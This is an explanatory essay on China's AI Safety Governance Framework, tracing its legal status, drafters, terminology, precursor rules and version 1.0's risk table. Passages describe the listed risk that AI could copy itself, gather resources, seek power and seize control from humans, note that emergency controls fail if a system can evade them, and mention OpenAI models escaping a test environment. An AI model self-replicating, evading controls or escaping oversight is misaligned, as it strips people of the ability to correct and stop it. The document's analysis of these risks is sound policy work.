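# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its single list of AI risks

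## What the framework is, who writes it and what its key words mean

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese document that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into a single classification and pairs them with countermeasures. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024. The classification includes both biased outputs and AI seizing control from humans. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists bias and discrimination second among the flaws of models and algorithms. Seven pages later, after items on poisoned training data, chip export restrictions, phishing emails and fake news, it lists the risk that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), still includes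 both risks in one classification, with algorithmic bias among the risks of the technology itself and escape from human control among its wider effects on society.

Each version opens with principles and then sets out risks, technical countermeasures, wider governance measures and guidelines for people who build or use AI. Version 3.0 also has three appendices, on grading risks, on AI agents and on trustworthy AI. The English text has grown from under thirty pages in 2024 to about eighty.

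### Legal status

The framework binds nobody. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe version 2.0 as non-regulatory guidance. They compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which American companies may adopt or ignore. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, used the label "technical document" when it announced version 2.0, in a notice that Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates. That label puts the framework below every rank of Chinese rule and national standard:

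| Rank | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binding, subject to the laws |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and regulators such as the CAC | Binding in the issuer's field; the 2023 interim measures on generative AI are an example |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Products and services must meet it |
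| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standardisation authority | Voluntary, unless a law, rule or contract refers to it |
| Technical document | TC260 or its secretariat | Guidance |

TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI, is closely related to the framework. It belongs to a series of "standards-related technical documents" (标准相关技术文件), the lowest rank of document. The committee's secretariat organises the writing of these guides and issues them itself, to publicise existing standards and give practical advice on current topics. TC260 can rewrite the framework every year because a technical document does not need the approval that a national standard does.

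Guidance can still put pressure on companies. When China Central Television asked how a document without legal force would get firms to act, the law scholar Wen Yuheng answered that regulators can measure a company against it, and that firms which follow it will win more trust from users. The Chinese text, carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), uses the word 标尺 (a measuring rule), which the English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), gives as "benchmark". The English version says that regulators "may" use the document this way, which is much weaker than saying they must.

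The framework's guidance can also become formal standards or binding rules. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, described one route in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on version 3.0. Industry groups collect cases, bring AI users and security vendors together and write association standards, some of which may become industry or national standards. Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the American one does. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC has been in no hurry to make new binding law since it issued its rules on generative AI, and the annual framework lets it keep its influence in the meantime.

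### Authors

TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) works under the Standardization Administration of China and writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It drafts the framework under the guidance of the CAC. The CAC is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, so the same institution has a state name and a party name.

CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on version 2.0. It normally handles cyberattacks and network failures. TC260 organised the work on version 3.0, according to the CAC's notice, which the state news agency Xinhua carried as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The notice names two participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technical Support Centre. It doesn't name CNCERT/CC, but it also mentions "other professional institutions",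 which could include it. Sheehan and Singer place both CNCERT/CC and TC260 under the CAC.

Officials of the two named bodies explained the new version on state media. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Data and Technical Support Centre, said in a China Central Television report republished by 央广网 that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the Academy, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators inspect samples. Both officials focused on testing and inspection, and neither dwelt on ethics or far-off catastrophe, which gives some idea of the drafters' priorities.

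Companies and universities also take part. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list China's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations alongside leading laboratories, universities and firms, including Alibaba and Huawei. They read this as a coalition of regulators, academics and business that could make the text a base for later policy. A similar group drafted TC260's January 2026 guide, including CNCERT/CC, the Data and Technical Support Centre, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and two of the largest state banks. Such lists are only modest evidence of influence, because they show who took part but not whose wording was kept.

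### Audience

If the CAC and TC260 publish the framework mainly for foreigners, its passages on loss of control may be diplomacy. Those passages are better evidence of what officials think and which standards will follow if the main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

Sheehan and Singer set out evidence on both sides. They give three signs that the framework is aimed at an audience abroad. TC260 said version 1.0 was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that the Chinese government announced in 2023. Both versions 1.0 and 2.0 came with an official English translation, and some passages call for countries to share information on AI threats. An expert whom China Daily quoted on version 2.0 also presented it as a step towards "international norms". European standards specialists do read the English version. *TC260 Published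 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, directs readers to the translation at the back of the bilingual file.

There is stronger evidence that the framework is meant for domestic use. The CAC released version 2.0 at the annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. At the UN, China instead presented a loosely worded plan for international cooperation on using AI. Version 1.0 also had practical effects in China within months, when TC260 drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is primarily for domestic use, and that abroad it lets China lead by example without preparing any particular agreement.

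The release of version 3.0 fits that reading. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, a provincial capital. The Chinese preface no longer mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative, though the CAC's notice does. For international cooperation, TC260 now points to the World AI Cooperation Organization. A year earlier, Geopolitechs had predicted that such a body would represent China abroad while the CAC kept to its domestic system. The framework is still partly meant for foreign readers, since Li Yangchun called China's approach a practical reference for the rest of the world and the eighty-page document was translated.

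### 安全 and 伦理

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". According to a translator's note to MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), an official plan for AI standards, "safety" means protection from accidental harm and "security" means protection from deliberate harm, and the translators choose between them at their own discretion. Their choice varies even within this document, where the same final category is "Safety and governance" in one diagram and "Security and governance" in the next.

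TC260's own translators render 安全 in two ways on the cover of version 3.0. It is translated as "security" in the committee's name, 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会, which becomes a committee "on Cybersecurity", and as "safety" in the title, 人工智能安全治理框架, which becomes "AI Safety Governance Framework". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, prints several passages from version 2.0 in Chinese and English. In one, AI is to develop in a way that is 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable, and controllable". In another, the spread of weapons knowledge threatens 和平安全, "peace and security".

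The translators tend to render 安全 as "security" for states, networks and supply chains, and as "safety" for AI in general, but not consistently. In version 1.0, the "security risks" of unlawfully collecting training data appear under a heading about "inherent safety risks". The item on AI-generated content uses both words in one sentence, which covers the safety of people's lives and property, national security and "ideological security". An English reader who takes "AI safety" to mean research on keeping advanced systems under control will therefore misjudge the scope, since politically forbidden text is a 安全 risk too. Reading every 安全 as state security would be just as wrong, because in version 3.0 the word also covers robots that injure people in factories, operating theatres and traffic.

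伦理 (*lunli*) is the ordinary word for ethics, but it too covers more than many English speakers would expect. Its first character refers to the proper relations between people, which may help explain why the "Ethical risks" of version 1.0 include changing attitudes to work, childbearing and education. The same heading also covers AI that becomes uncontrollable. TC260 is not alone in using the word this broadly. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), from 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, a research institute under the industry ministry, divides the 伦理 risks of AI into five kinds: infringement of personal rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control. In July 2026 a forum in Beijing met under the title "AI ethics and governance" (人工智能伦理与治理). *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026), a report on the forum, has 安全 risks in its headline and was prompted by the escape of OpenAI models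 from a test environment that summer.

Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) had no settled Chinese definition for AI when Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote its entry in the Tsinghua CISS glossary. Working from version 2.0 of the framework, Li proposed that control is lost when a system does not operate towards the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. TC260 had also used the word for knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching terrorists.

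Chinese writers do draw distinctions within broad terms such as AI 安全. A 2026 editorial in the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展*, separates two layers of worry about it. The first is the fear that AI will get out of control, which the editorial says is found mainly among the leading AI companies and compares to early alarm about steam engines and cars. The second is disorder in daily life once personal agents make decisions for people, which raises questions about liability, data ownership and the limits of privacy. The editorial argues that the two layers need different policies and that the second is the real problem at present.

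### The ethics–safety split and the two questions

That editorial comes close to the ethics–safety split, a division best known from the United States and Britain. People who work on AI ethics mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discriminatory hiring tools and intrusive surveillance, while people who work on AI safety mostly study catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, including loss of human control. Critics on the ethics side argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI hurts now and flatters the companies building the systems. People on the safety side reply that an irreversible disaster leaves no chance to try again, so the work has to be done before the harm occurs. Many researchers do both kinds of work and think the dispute is a mistake.

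Whether a single list of risks prevents such a split in China depends on the people and institutions involved. Those who test models for bias may share committees, budgets and methods with those who test them for loss of control, or the two groups may work separately on risks that appear in the same list.

Whether the framework subordinates ethics and safety to the state's priorities is a separate question from whether it holds the two camps together. It concerns who decides when items on the list compete. In the principles of version 1.0, TC260 put safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests" directly before protecting citizens' rights, and did not say which gives way if they conflict. Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. A state might hold the two camps together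 by making both serve its ends, or it might leave ethics and safety to the experts and the camps might still quarrel.

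## Ethics rules and security rules before the framework, 2017 to 2024

Chinese officials had been writing principles and rules for AI for seven years before TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework. Most of the documents came from two offices. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which steers and funds research, presented its work as ethics (伦理) and usually acted through an expert committee. The CAC used its powers over networks and data to write binding rules for online services. A split between ethics and safety inside the Chinese government would most easily have opened between these two offices.

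| Date | Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Instructs government bodies |
| June 2019 | Governance principles for AI | Expert committee under the science ministry | None |
| January 2021 | Practice guide on AI "ethical security risks" | TC260 | Guidance |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | The same expert committee | None |
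| March 2022 (in force) | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other bodies | Binding |
| January 2023 (in force) | Rules on synthetic media | CAC and two ministries | Binding |
| August 2023 (in force) | Interim measures on generative AI | CAC and six other bodies | Binding |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Diplomatic statement |
| December 2023 (in force) | Trial measures for ethics review | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Binding on institutions that do the research |

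### The science ministry's ethics documents

The 2017 plan was mainly an industrial strategy. The State Council presented AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth, according to *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a discussion draft by researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University. The State Council also told officials to look ahead and minimize risks. The risks listed in the plan were upheaval in employment, damage to law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and strain on the norms of international relations. The goal for 2025 was to have a first set of AI laws and ethical norms and the ability to assess and control 安全 risks. The State Council assigned this work to ministries and placed no direct duties on companies.

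The science ministry's expert committee published its governance principles two years later. Gu and colleagues list all eight: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Under safety and controllability, the committee asked for systems that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. These requirements describe dependable engineering more than protection against losing human control of AI. The committee came closer to addressing loss of control under agile governance, where it called for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

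The same committee issued ethical norms for AI in September 2021. The science ministry's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), describes them as a more detailed version of the 2019 principles, drafted with public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness in mind. The committee set six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. For example, developers should allow for the needs of different groups when they collect data and design algorithms, and suppliers should offer alternatives to people who cannot easily use an AI product.

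One of the six basic requirements is that AI should be controllable and trustworthy. People must have the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with it and stop the system at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. The requirement therefore covers both a customer who wants to reach a human clerk and human control of AI in general, and the committee did not distinguish between the two.

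The norms' eighteen requirements had no legal force. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the text does not explain how the norms would be enforced or mention punishments.

The party and the government began to change that in March 2022, when their central offices jointly issued opinions on governing the ethics of science and technology. The opinions covered all of science, including medicine and biology, and set out five general principles: promote human well-being, respect the right to life, uphold fairness, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent. TC260 listed the same five first, in the same order, among the nine principles in its ethics guidelines of May 2026, which appear in SESEC's *Translation of Official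 Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

The trial measures for ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, required universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to set up an ethics committee if their work on AI touched on ethically sensitive matters. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* reported that the measures added requirements for review during the research and development of certain AI applications. Most of the CAC's controls apply at a later stage.

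For some kinds of work, the measures also require outside experts to check the committee's decision. Two of these kinds involve AI. The first is highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health, and the second is algorithms and applications that can sway the public. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which compares the risks that governments and companies name in their AI policies, quotes the Chinese wording of the second as "capable of mobilizing public opinion and guiding social consciousness" and takes it as a sign of official concern about social stability. So by the end of 2023, "ethics" in Chinese administration included a political test as well as concerns about patients, users and autonomous machines.

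The CAC was not among the ten bodies that issued the measures, but Gu and colleagues group the measures with the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law as part of the foundation of a system centred on data and algorithm security. Several ministries have since issued trial guidelines specifically on AI ethics review, according to CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence*.

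### The CAC's rules for online services

The CAC was quicker to impose duties. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news feed, a shop or a delivery app, came into force in March 2022. It issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. Western AI ethics researchers would recognize many of the harms the rules cover: designs that cause addiction or overspending, unfair price differences between customers, and scheduling software that worsens delivery workers' pay and hours. Other provisions deal with fake news and the manipulation of trending lists, and require companies to promote "mainstream values". Regulators can order a company to suspend updates and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, a small sum for a large platform.

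The rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover text, images, voices and video generated or altered with AI. Providers must label material that could mislead the public, and services that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned. The listed harms are again mixed, and include fake news, threats to national security and damage to a person's reputation.

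In August 2023 the interim measures on generative AI extended this approach to chatbots and image generators. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They must also take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when designing algorithms, choosing training data and running the service. The measures also cover privacy, intellectual property and people's rights over their own image. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* matches these measures alone to 20 categories in its risk classification. It also finds one category, disrupting social order, that no policy outside China mentions. TC260's testing requirements for the same services, published in 2024, put the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination in a single list of 31 risks.

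None of the three sets of rules deals with AI escaping human control. The interim measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, which leaves out much of the work in which researchers would first meet that danger. The heaviest duties depend on a service's influence over the public, not the model's technical power. A provider must file its algorithm with the CAC and carry out a security assessment if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

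Many companies complied with the filing duty. By November 2024 they had filed nearly 2,500 synthetic media algorithms and 252 generative AI products and had registered another 57 products, according to 中国信息通信研究院 (2024), in *人工智能风险治理报告*. The institute, a research academy under the industry ministry, presents the filings as a good example for the industry. The filings show that the CAC's track had a working administrative routine, which the ethics track lacked until its last document. They give little indication of whether filing made the systems less biased or safer.

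The two offices' work also overlapped. The CAC's first two sets of rules require companies to have an ethics review system, though they don't specify its form, and the science ministry was one of the six bodies that issued the generative AI measures with the CAC. Both the ethics documents and the CAC's rules cover discrimination and privacy. The main difference in subject matter was human control, which the ethics documents repeatedly call for and the CAC's rules leave out. This is nearly the reverse of the Western split between AI ethics and AI safety, in which loss of control is the safety camp's subject.

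### TC260's guide of January 2021

Standards bodies had already begun to combine the two subjects. In July 2020 the Standardization Administration of China (2020) and four other bodies, including the CAC and the science ministry, drew up guidelines for a national system of AI standards. Gu and colleagues describe the plan as a system that runs on two wheels, 安全 and ethics. The 安全 part was larger, with six divisions ranging from data, algorithms and models to testing and finished products, while the ethics part focused on particular fields such as medicine, transport and emergency rescue.

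TC260 issued a practice guide on ethics less than six months later, on 5 January 2021. Its title, 人工智能伦理安全风险防范指引, combines ethics and security in the phrase 伦理安全风险, "ethical security risks". Xu (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks* that the guide was based on a 2019 document that advocates fairness, security and privacy. This description fits the governance principles of the science ministry's committee. If those were the source, TC260 turned a text from the ethics track into advice on managing risk.

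SESEC summarised the guide in English at the time. TC260 addressed it to everyone who researches, designs, manufactures, deploys or uses AI, and set out preventive measures for each group. The summary mentions four kinds of risk: harm to social values, infringement of individual rights, damage to fairness, and unclear responsibility. SESEC observed that Chinese standards work on AI had until then dealt mainly with the technology and its uses in industry and society.

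SESEC's summary doesn't mention loss of control, but the guide very probably did. The four risks that SESEC mentions match four of the five kinds of 伦理 risk that 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, the industry ministry's institute, set out in 2025, and the fifth is loss of control. The close match suggests that the institute's scheme descends from TC260's, directly or through other Chinese writing. TC260 had also considered the subject in a 2019 white paper, where it worried that "emergence", meaning unplanned abilities or behaviour, would make algorithms harder to understand, and that autonomy could lead them to improve themselves.

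A security committee had therefore very likely put discrimination and loss of control under one heading more than three and a half years before version 1.0. This weakens the idea that the framework was the first to bring the two subjects together, or that loss of control entered Chinese standards only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made it a common topic worldwide. The guide was still in use in January 2026, when TC260 referred organisations to it for assessing the ethical effects of planned AI applications.

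The guide covered much less than the later framework, however. It dealt only with ethical risks, so it did not have to rank them against poisoned training data, cyberattacks or the supply of chips, or explain how they were related. It was also only guidance, and the CAC's binding rules of the next two years did not take up any concern it may have had with control. Although the two subjects were now in one document, no one was yet required to test for both.

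### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Version 1.0 says it implements the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text. Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) files it under subjects as varied as sustainable development, information security, the treaty against biological weapons and the criminal use of technology.

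The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains eleven proposals. On safety, China calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, with different management for different levels and categories. China also wants developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Developers should also build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, a requirement similar in wording to one from the science ministry's committee in 2019. The Initiative does not define loss of control or specify who should step in if it happened.

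Under the proposal on fairness, developers should avoid bias and discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished product. Another proposal, on privacy, opposes the theft, leaking and illegal collection of personal information. The eighth proposal begins "We should put ethics first" and calls for ethical guidelines, systems of accountability and ethics review. China had published trial measures for ethics review ten days before the announcement.

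Proposals that protect state interests come earlier in the list. Under the second, suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of other countries, and AI should not be used to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The fourth is against exclusive groups of countries and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a plain reference to American controls on chip exports. Under these passages, other governments would leave China's political system and its access to hardware alone. The request for human control would apply to developers everywhere, to Chinese companies as much as to American ones. The order of the proposals is weak evidence of priority, since nothing in the text gives earlier ones more weight.

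At a week of TC260 meetings in early November 2023, Gao Lin, director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards, SESEC reported. Version 1.0, which TC260 released ten months later, begins with the aim of coordinating governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, the same six groups in the same order as in the Initiative. Xi's Initiative called in general terms for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair, but it didn't classify risks, so TC260 had to write the classification itself.

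## Version 1.0, September 2024: loss of control listed under ethics

TC260 released version 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, the opening day of that year's Cybersecurity Week. In July the Communist Party's leadership had called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" without describing one. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, saw the framework as an early sign of what such a system might contain in *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). Gao Lin of the CAC counted the framework among the government's "landmark achievements" on AI that year, according to *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) by the regulatory news service MLex.

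The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks: 13 inherent risks and 13 application risks. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, or computing systems. Application risks come from the way people use, misuse or attack AI, and TC260 sorts them by where the harm occurs: cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking ("cognitive" risks) or ethics. The last of the 26, under ethics, is that AI might become uncontrollable.

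### How the document works

The framework begins with eleven aims and four principles. One aim in the English text is to "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". The Chinese phrase, 第一要务, is stronger and means roughly "the first task". The next aim makes preventing risk the "starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 gave first place to both and did not say how to choose between them. The four principles are tolerance combined with prudence, quick adjustment to new risks, joint use of technical and management measures, and international openness. Under the second, TC260 committed to looking for risks in "the technology itself and its application" and to changing its measures as the risks changed. The framework's two classes of risk come from that distinction between the technology and its application.

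After the risks, the framework lists 21 technical measures for developers, service providers and users, and ten broader governance measures that also involve government departments, industry associations and social organisations. It ends with ten points of advice for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key areas such as government and critical infrastructure, and six for the general public. Some of the advice is practical engineering, such as that developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. The framework also advises the public to read the service terms carefully before using an AI product, which China Media Project considers unrealistic because few users anywhere do so.

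A table at the end of the framework lists technical measures for each risk separately, but governance measures only for whole groups of risks. All thirteen application risks, for example, share the same five governance measures: graded management of AI systems, traceability, training of specialists, public education with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. The table below lists all 26 risks and their technical measures in shortened wording, with TC260's item numbers.

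| Group | Risk | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherent:** models and algorithms | 3.1.1(a) Workings that people cannot explain or predict | 4.1.1(a) Make systems easier to explain and predict |
| | 3.1.1(b) Bias and discrimination | 4.1.1(b) Adopt secure development standards that remove flaws and discriminatory tendencies |
| | 3.1.1(c) Weak robustness in changing or hostile conditions | 4.1.1(b) |
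| | 3.1.1(d) Theft of a model or tampering with it | 4.1.1(b) |
| | 3.1.1(e) Unreliable output, including hallucination | 4.1.1(a), (b) |
| | 3.1.1(f) Adversarial attacks, in which crafted inputs mislead a model | 4.1.1(b) |
| **Inherent:** data | 3.1.2(a) Illegal collection and use of data | 4.1.2(a) Follow rules on data and personal information |
| | 3.1.2(b) Improper or poisoned training data | 4.1.2(b) Protect intellectual property; (c) exclude weapons data; (d) secure sensitive data; (e) use accurate, diverse data and filter out bias; (f) obey cross-border and export rules |
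| | 3.1.2(c) Poor labelling of training data | 4.1.2(e) |
| | 3.1.2(d) Data leaks | 4.1.2(c), (d) |
| **Inherent:** systems | 3.1.3(a) Software defects and back doors | 4.1.3(a) Disclose how systems work and label outputs; (b) protect platforms that host several models |
| | 3.1.3(b) Insecure computing infrastructure | 4.1.3(c) Run computing platforms safely and without interruption |
| | 3.1.3(c) Foreign restrictions on chips, software and tools | 4.1.3(d) Watch the supply chain and repair flaws |
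| **Application:** cyberspace | 3.2.1(a) Harmful information and content | 4.2.1(a) Prevent interference with a running model |
| | 3.2.1(b) Fakes that mislead people or pass identity checks | 4.2.1(a) |
| | 3.2.1(c) Leaks when staff enter secrets into AI services | 4.2.1(b) Control the output of sensitive data |
| | 3.2.1(d) Use of AI in cyberattacks | 4.2.1(a) |
| | 3.2.1(e) Security flaws that spread when developers reuse a model | 4.2.1(a), (b) |
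| **Application:** real world | 3.2.2(a) Failures in transport, medicine, finance, energy and similar fields | 4.2.2(b) Trace end use to prevent weapons manufacture |
| | 3.2.2(b) Use of AI in crime | 4.2.2(a) Limit services and cut features open to abuse; (b) |
| | 3.2.2(c) Misuse for weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons | 4.2.2(a), (b) |
| **Application:** cognitive | 3.2.3(a) Stronger "information cocoons" | 4.2.3(b) Prevent abusive profiling of users |
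| | 3.2.3(b) Cognitive warfare | 4.2.3(a) Identify and regulate false output; (b); (c) develop detection of AI-generated content |
| **Application:** ethical | 3.2.4(a) Worse social discrimination and a wider gap in AI between regions | 4.2.4(a) Filter training data and check outputs |
| | 3.2.4(b) Disruption of the traditional social order | 4.2.4(a), (b) |
| | 3.2.4(c) AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | 4.2.4(b) Have emergency controls in key sectors |

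### Where the main concerns appear

TC260 sorted the list by where a problem starts or takes effect, so one kind of harm can appear several times. Bias, the clearest case, appears in five items. A model can be biased because of how people designed it (3.1.1(b)), because its training data were skewed (3.1.2(b)) or because the people who labelled the data made mistakes (3.1.2(c)). Its output can then spread prejudice online (3.2.1(a)), and an organisation can use AI to sort people into groups and treat them differently (3.2.4(a)). This arrangement suits engineers, who can look for the fault at each stage, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how well a group of people is protected and has to check all five items.

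The items on bias also list different grounds of discrimination. Under models and algorithms, TC260 lists discriminatory content about ethnicity, religion, nationality and region, but not sex. The countermeasure under ethics, 4.2.4(a), includes sex among the same eight grounds as the interim measures of 2023, so here TC260 was repeating a legal duty that many companies already had.

Privacy also appears in several places. TC260 lists data collection without consent and data leaks among the inherent risks, and the leaking of private information again under content safety. The item on information cocoons describes services that study users' habits and preferences to feed them more of the same. The matching measure covers systems that profile a user's "personal mindset". The Chinese text is more pointed, referring to a person's ideological leanings (个人思想倾向).

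TC260 gave content safety its own broad item, 3.2.1(a), which counts false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement of rights as dangerous content. The framework has separate entries for training data with "illegal" information and the use of AI for cognitive warfare.

Item 3.2.2(c) covers weapons misuse. TC260 worried that AI could greatly reduce the expertise a person needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles. The item also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, while more ordinary hacking, such as phishing and password cracking, is listed under cyberspace risks. Version 1.0 already included both the risk of weapons misuse and the advice to exclude weapons data from training, which version 2.0 repeats in practically the same English words. Sheehan and Singer, however, quote the advice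 from version 2.0 and count weapons misuse among the risks that show how far that version had developed.

"Loss of control" appears in two places with different meanings. Item 3.2.2(a), on transport, medicine and other traditional industries, lists it (失控) with degraded performance and interruption as a possible result of improper use or an outside attack. An example would be a driverless car that stops responding to its controls. The item under ethics uses a different phrase, 脱离控制, which means to break away from control, and describes a system that acts for itself.

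### Loss of control as an ethical risk

TC260 covered that second danger in one sentence, warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It did not say how likely any of this was, how one step would lead to another or what kind of system might do it. Self-awareness comes just before seeking power in the list, as though one led to the other. But a system could copy itself and gather resources without being aware of anything, so a developer who waited for signs of consciousness would be looking for the wrong thing.

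The Chinese sentence is more cautious than TC260's English version of it. The English wording is that "there is a risk" of these things happening, while the Chinese wording is that they cannot be ruled out (不排除), as the translation in *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a bilingual edition by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, shows. The Chinese also has AI competing with humans for control, where the official English has it attempting to seize control. In the item just before, on the social order, the official translation is milder than the Chinese. It has AI "transforming" traditional views on employment, fertility and education, but the Chinese verb, 颠覆, means to overturn or subvert them. The translation therefore has no consistent slant, but quoting only the English makes TC260 sound surer about an AI takeover than it was.

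The English heading over the item, "Ethical risks", also omits the word 安全 (safety or security). The Chinese heading is 伦理域安全风险, or "安全 risks in the domain of ethics". English readers may conclude that TC260 treated loss of control as an ethical issue rather than a safety one. In the Chinese version, it is a safety risk in the domain of ethics, just as phishing is a safety risk in the domain of networks.

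TC260 didn't explain why it put loss of control under ethics. It was most likely following precedent, since its 2021 practice guide had very probably done the same. The term 伦理 (ethics) is also broad enough to include loss of control, since a machine that competes with people for power would disturb the proper relations between them.

The structure of the list may also have mattered. TC260 wrote that AI's risks stem from technical flaws and from misuse, abuse and malicious use. A system that pursues power without anyone asking it to doesn't fit easily under misuse. Many researchers who study the problem would trace it to how developers train a model, which would make it an inherent risk. TC260 listed it as an application risk, so it paired it with measures for systems in use and paired the measures for building and training models with other risks.

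### Discrimination and loss of control in the closing table

For example, a company might train software for sorting job applications on the past decisions of an employer who mostly hired men from a few large cities. It would use the table to look up discrimination, 3.2.4(a), and find measure 4.2.4(a) next to it. That measure, which covers both gender and region, calls for filtering the records before training, checking the software's choices while adjusting the model, and continuing to check them once employers use the product. The separate entries for biased models and badly labelled data would lead the company to development standards and better data. The advice to developers also includes assessing possible biases and improving the sampling and testing of training data.

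TC260 did not define how unequal the results must be to count as discrimination or set a passing score, and filtering out "biased" records can itself distort the data. Still, the company would know from the instructions roughly what to do and at what stage.

The framework offers much less to a laboratory training a model that might be able to copy itself to other computers. The only measure listed against 3.2.4(c) is 4.2.4(b), which says that AI systems in government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health should have efficient emergency management and control measures. The laboratory belongs to none of these sectors, so the measure wouldn't apply to its model until someone deployed it in one. Even then, an emergency control is useful only if the operators notice the trouble in time and the system cannot get round the control.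 TC260 proposed no tests for either condition, for self-copying or for the pursuit of resources, and it didn't propose a point at which a developer should stop training.

The table matched each risk only with technical measures from the subsection with the same number, so risks under 3.2.4 could have only measures under 4.2.4. There were two of those, and one was about discrimination, which left the other for loss of control. The table is therefore doubtful evidence that TC260 took discrimination seriously but included loss of control for show.

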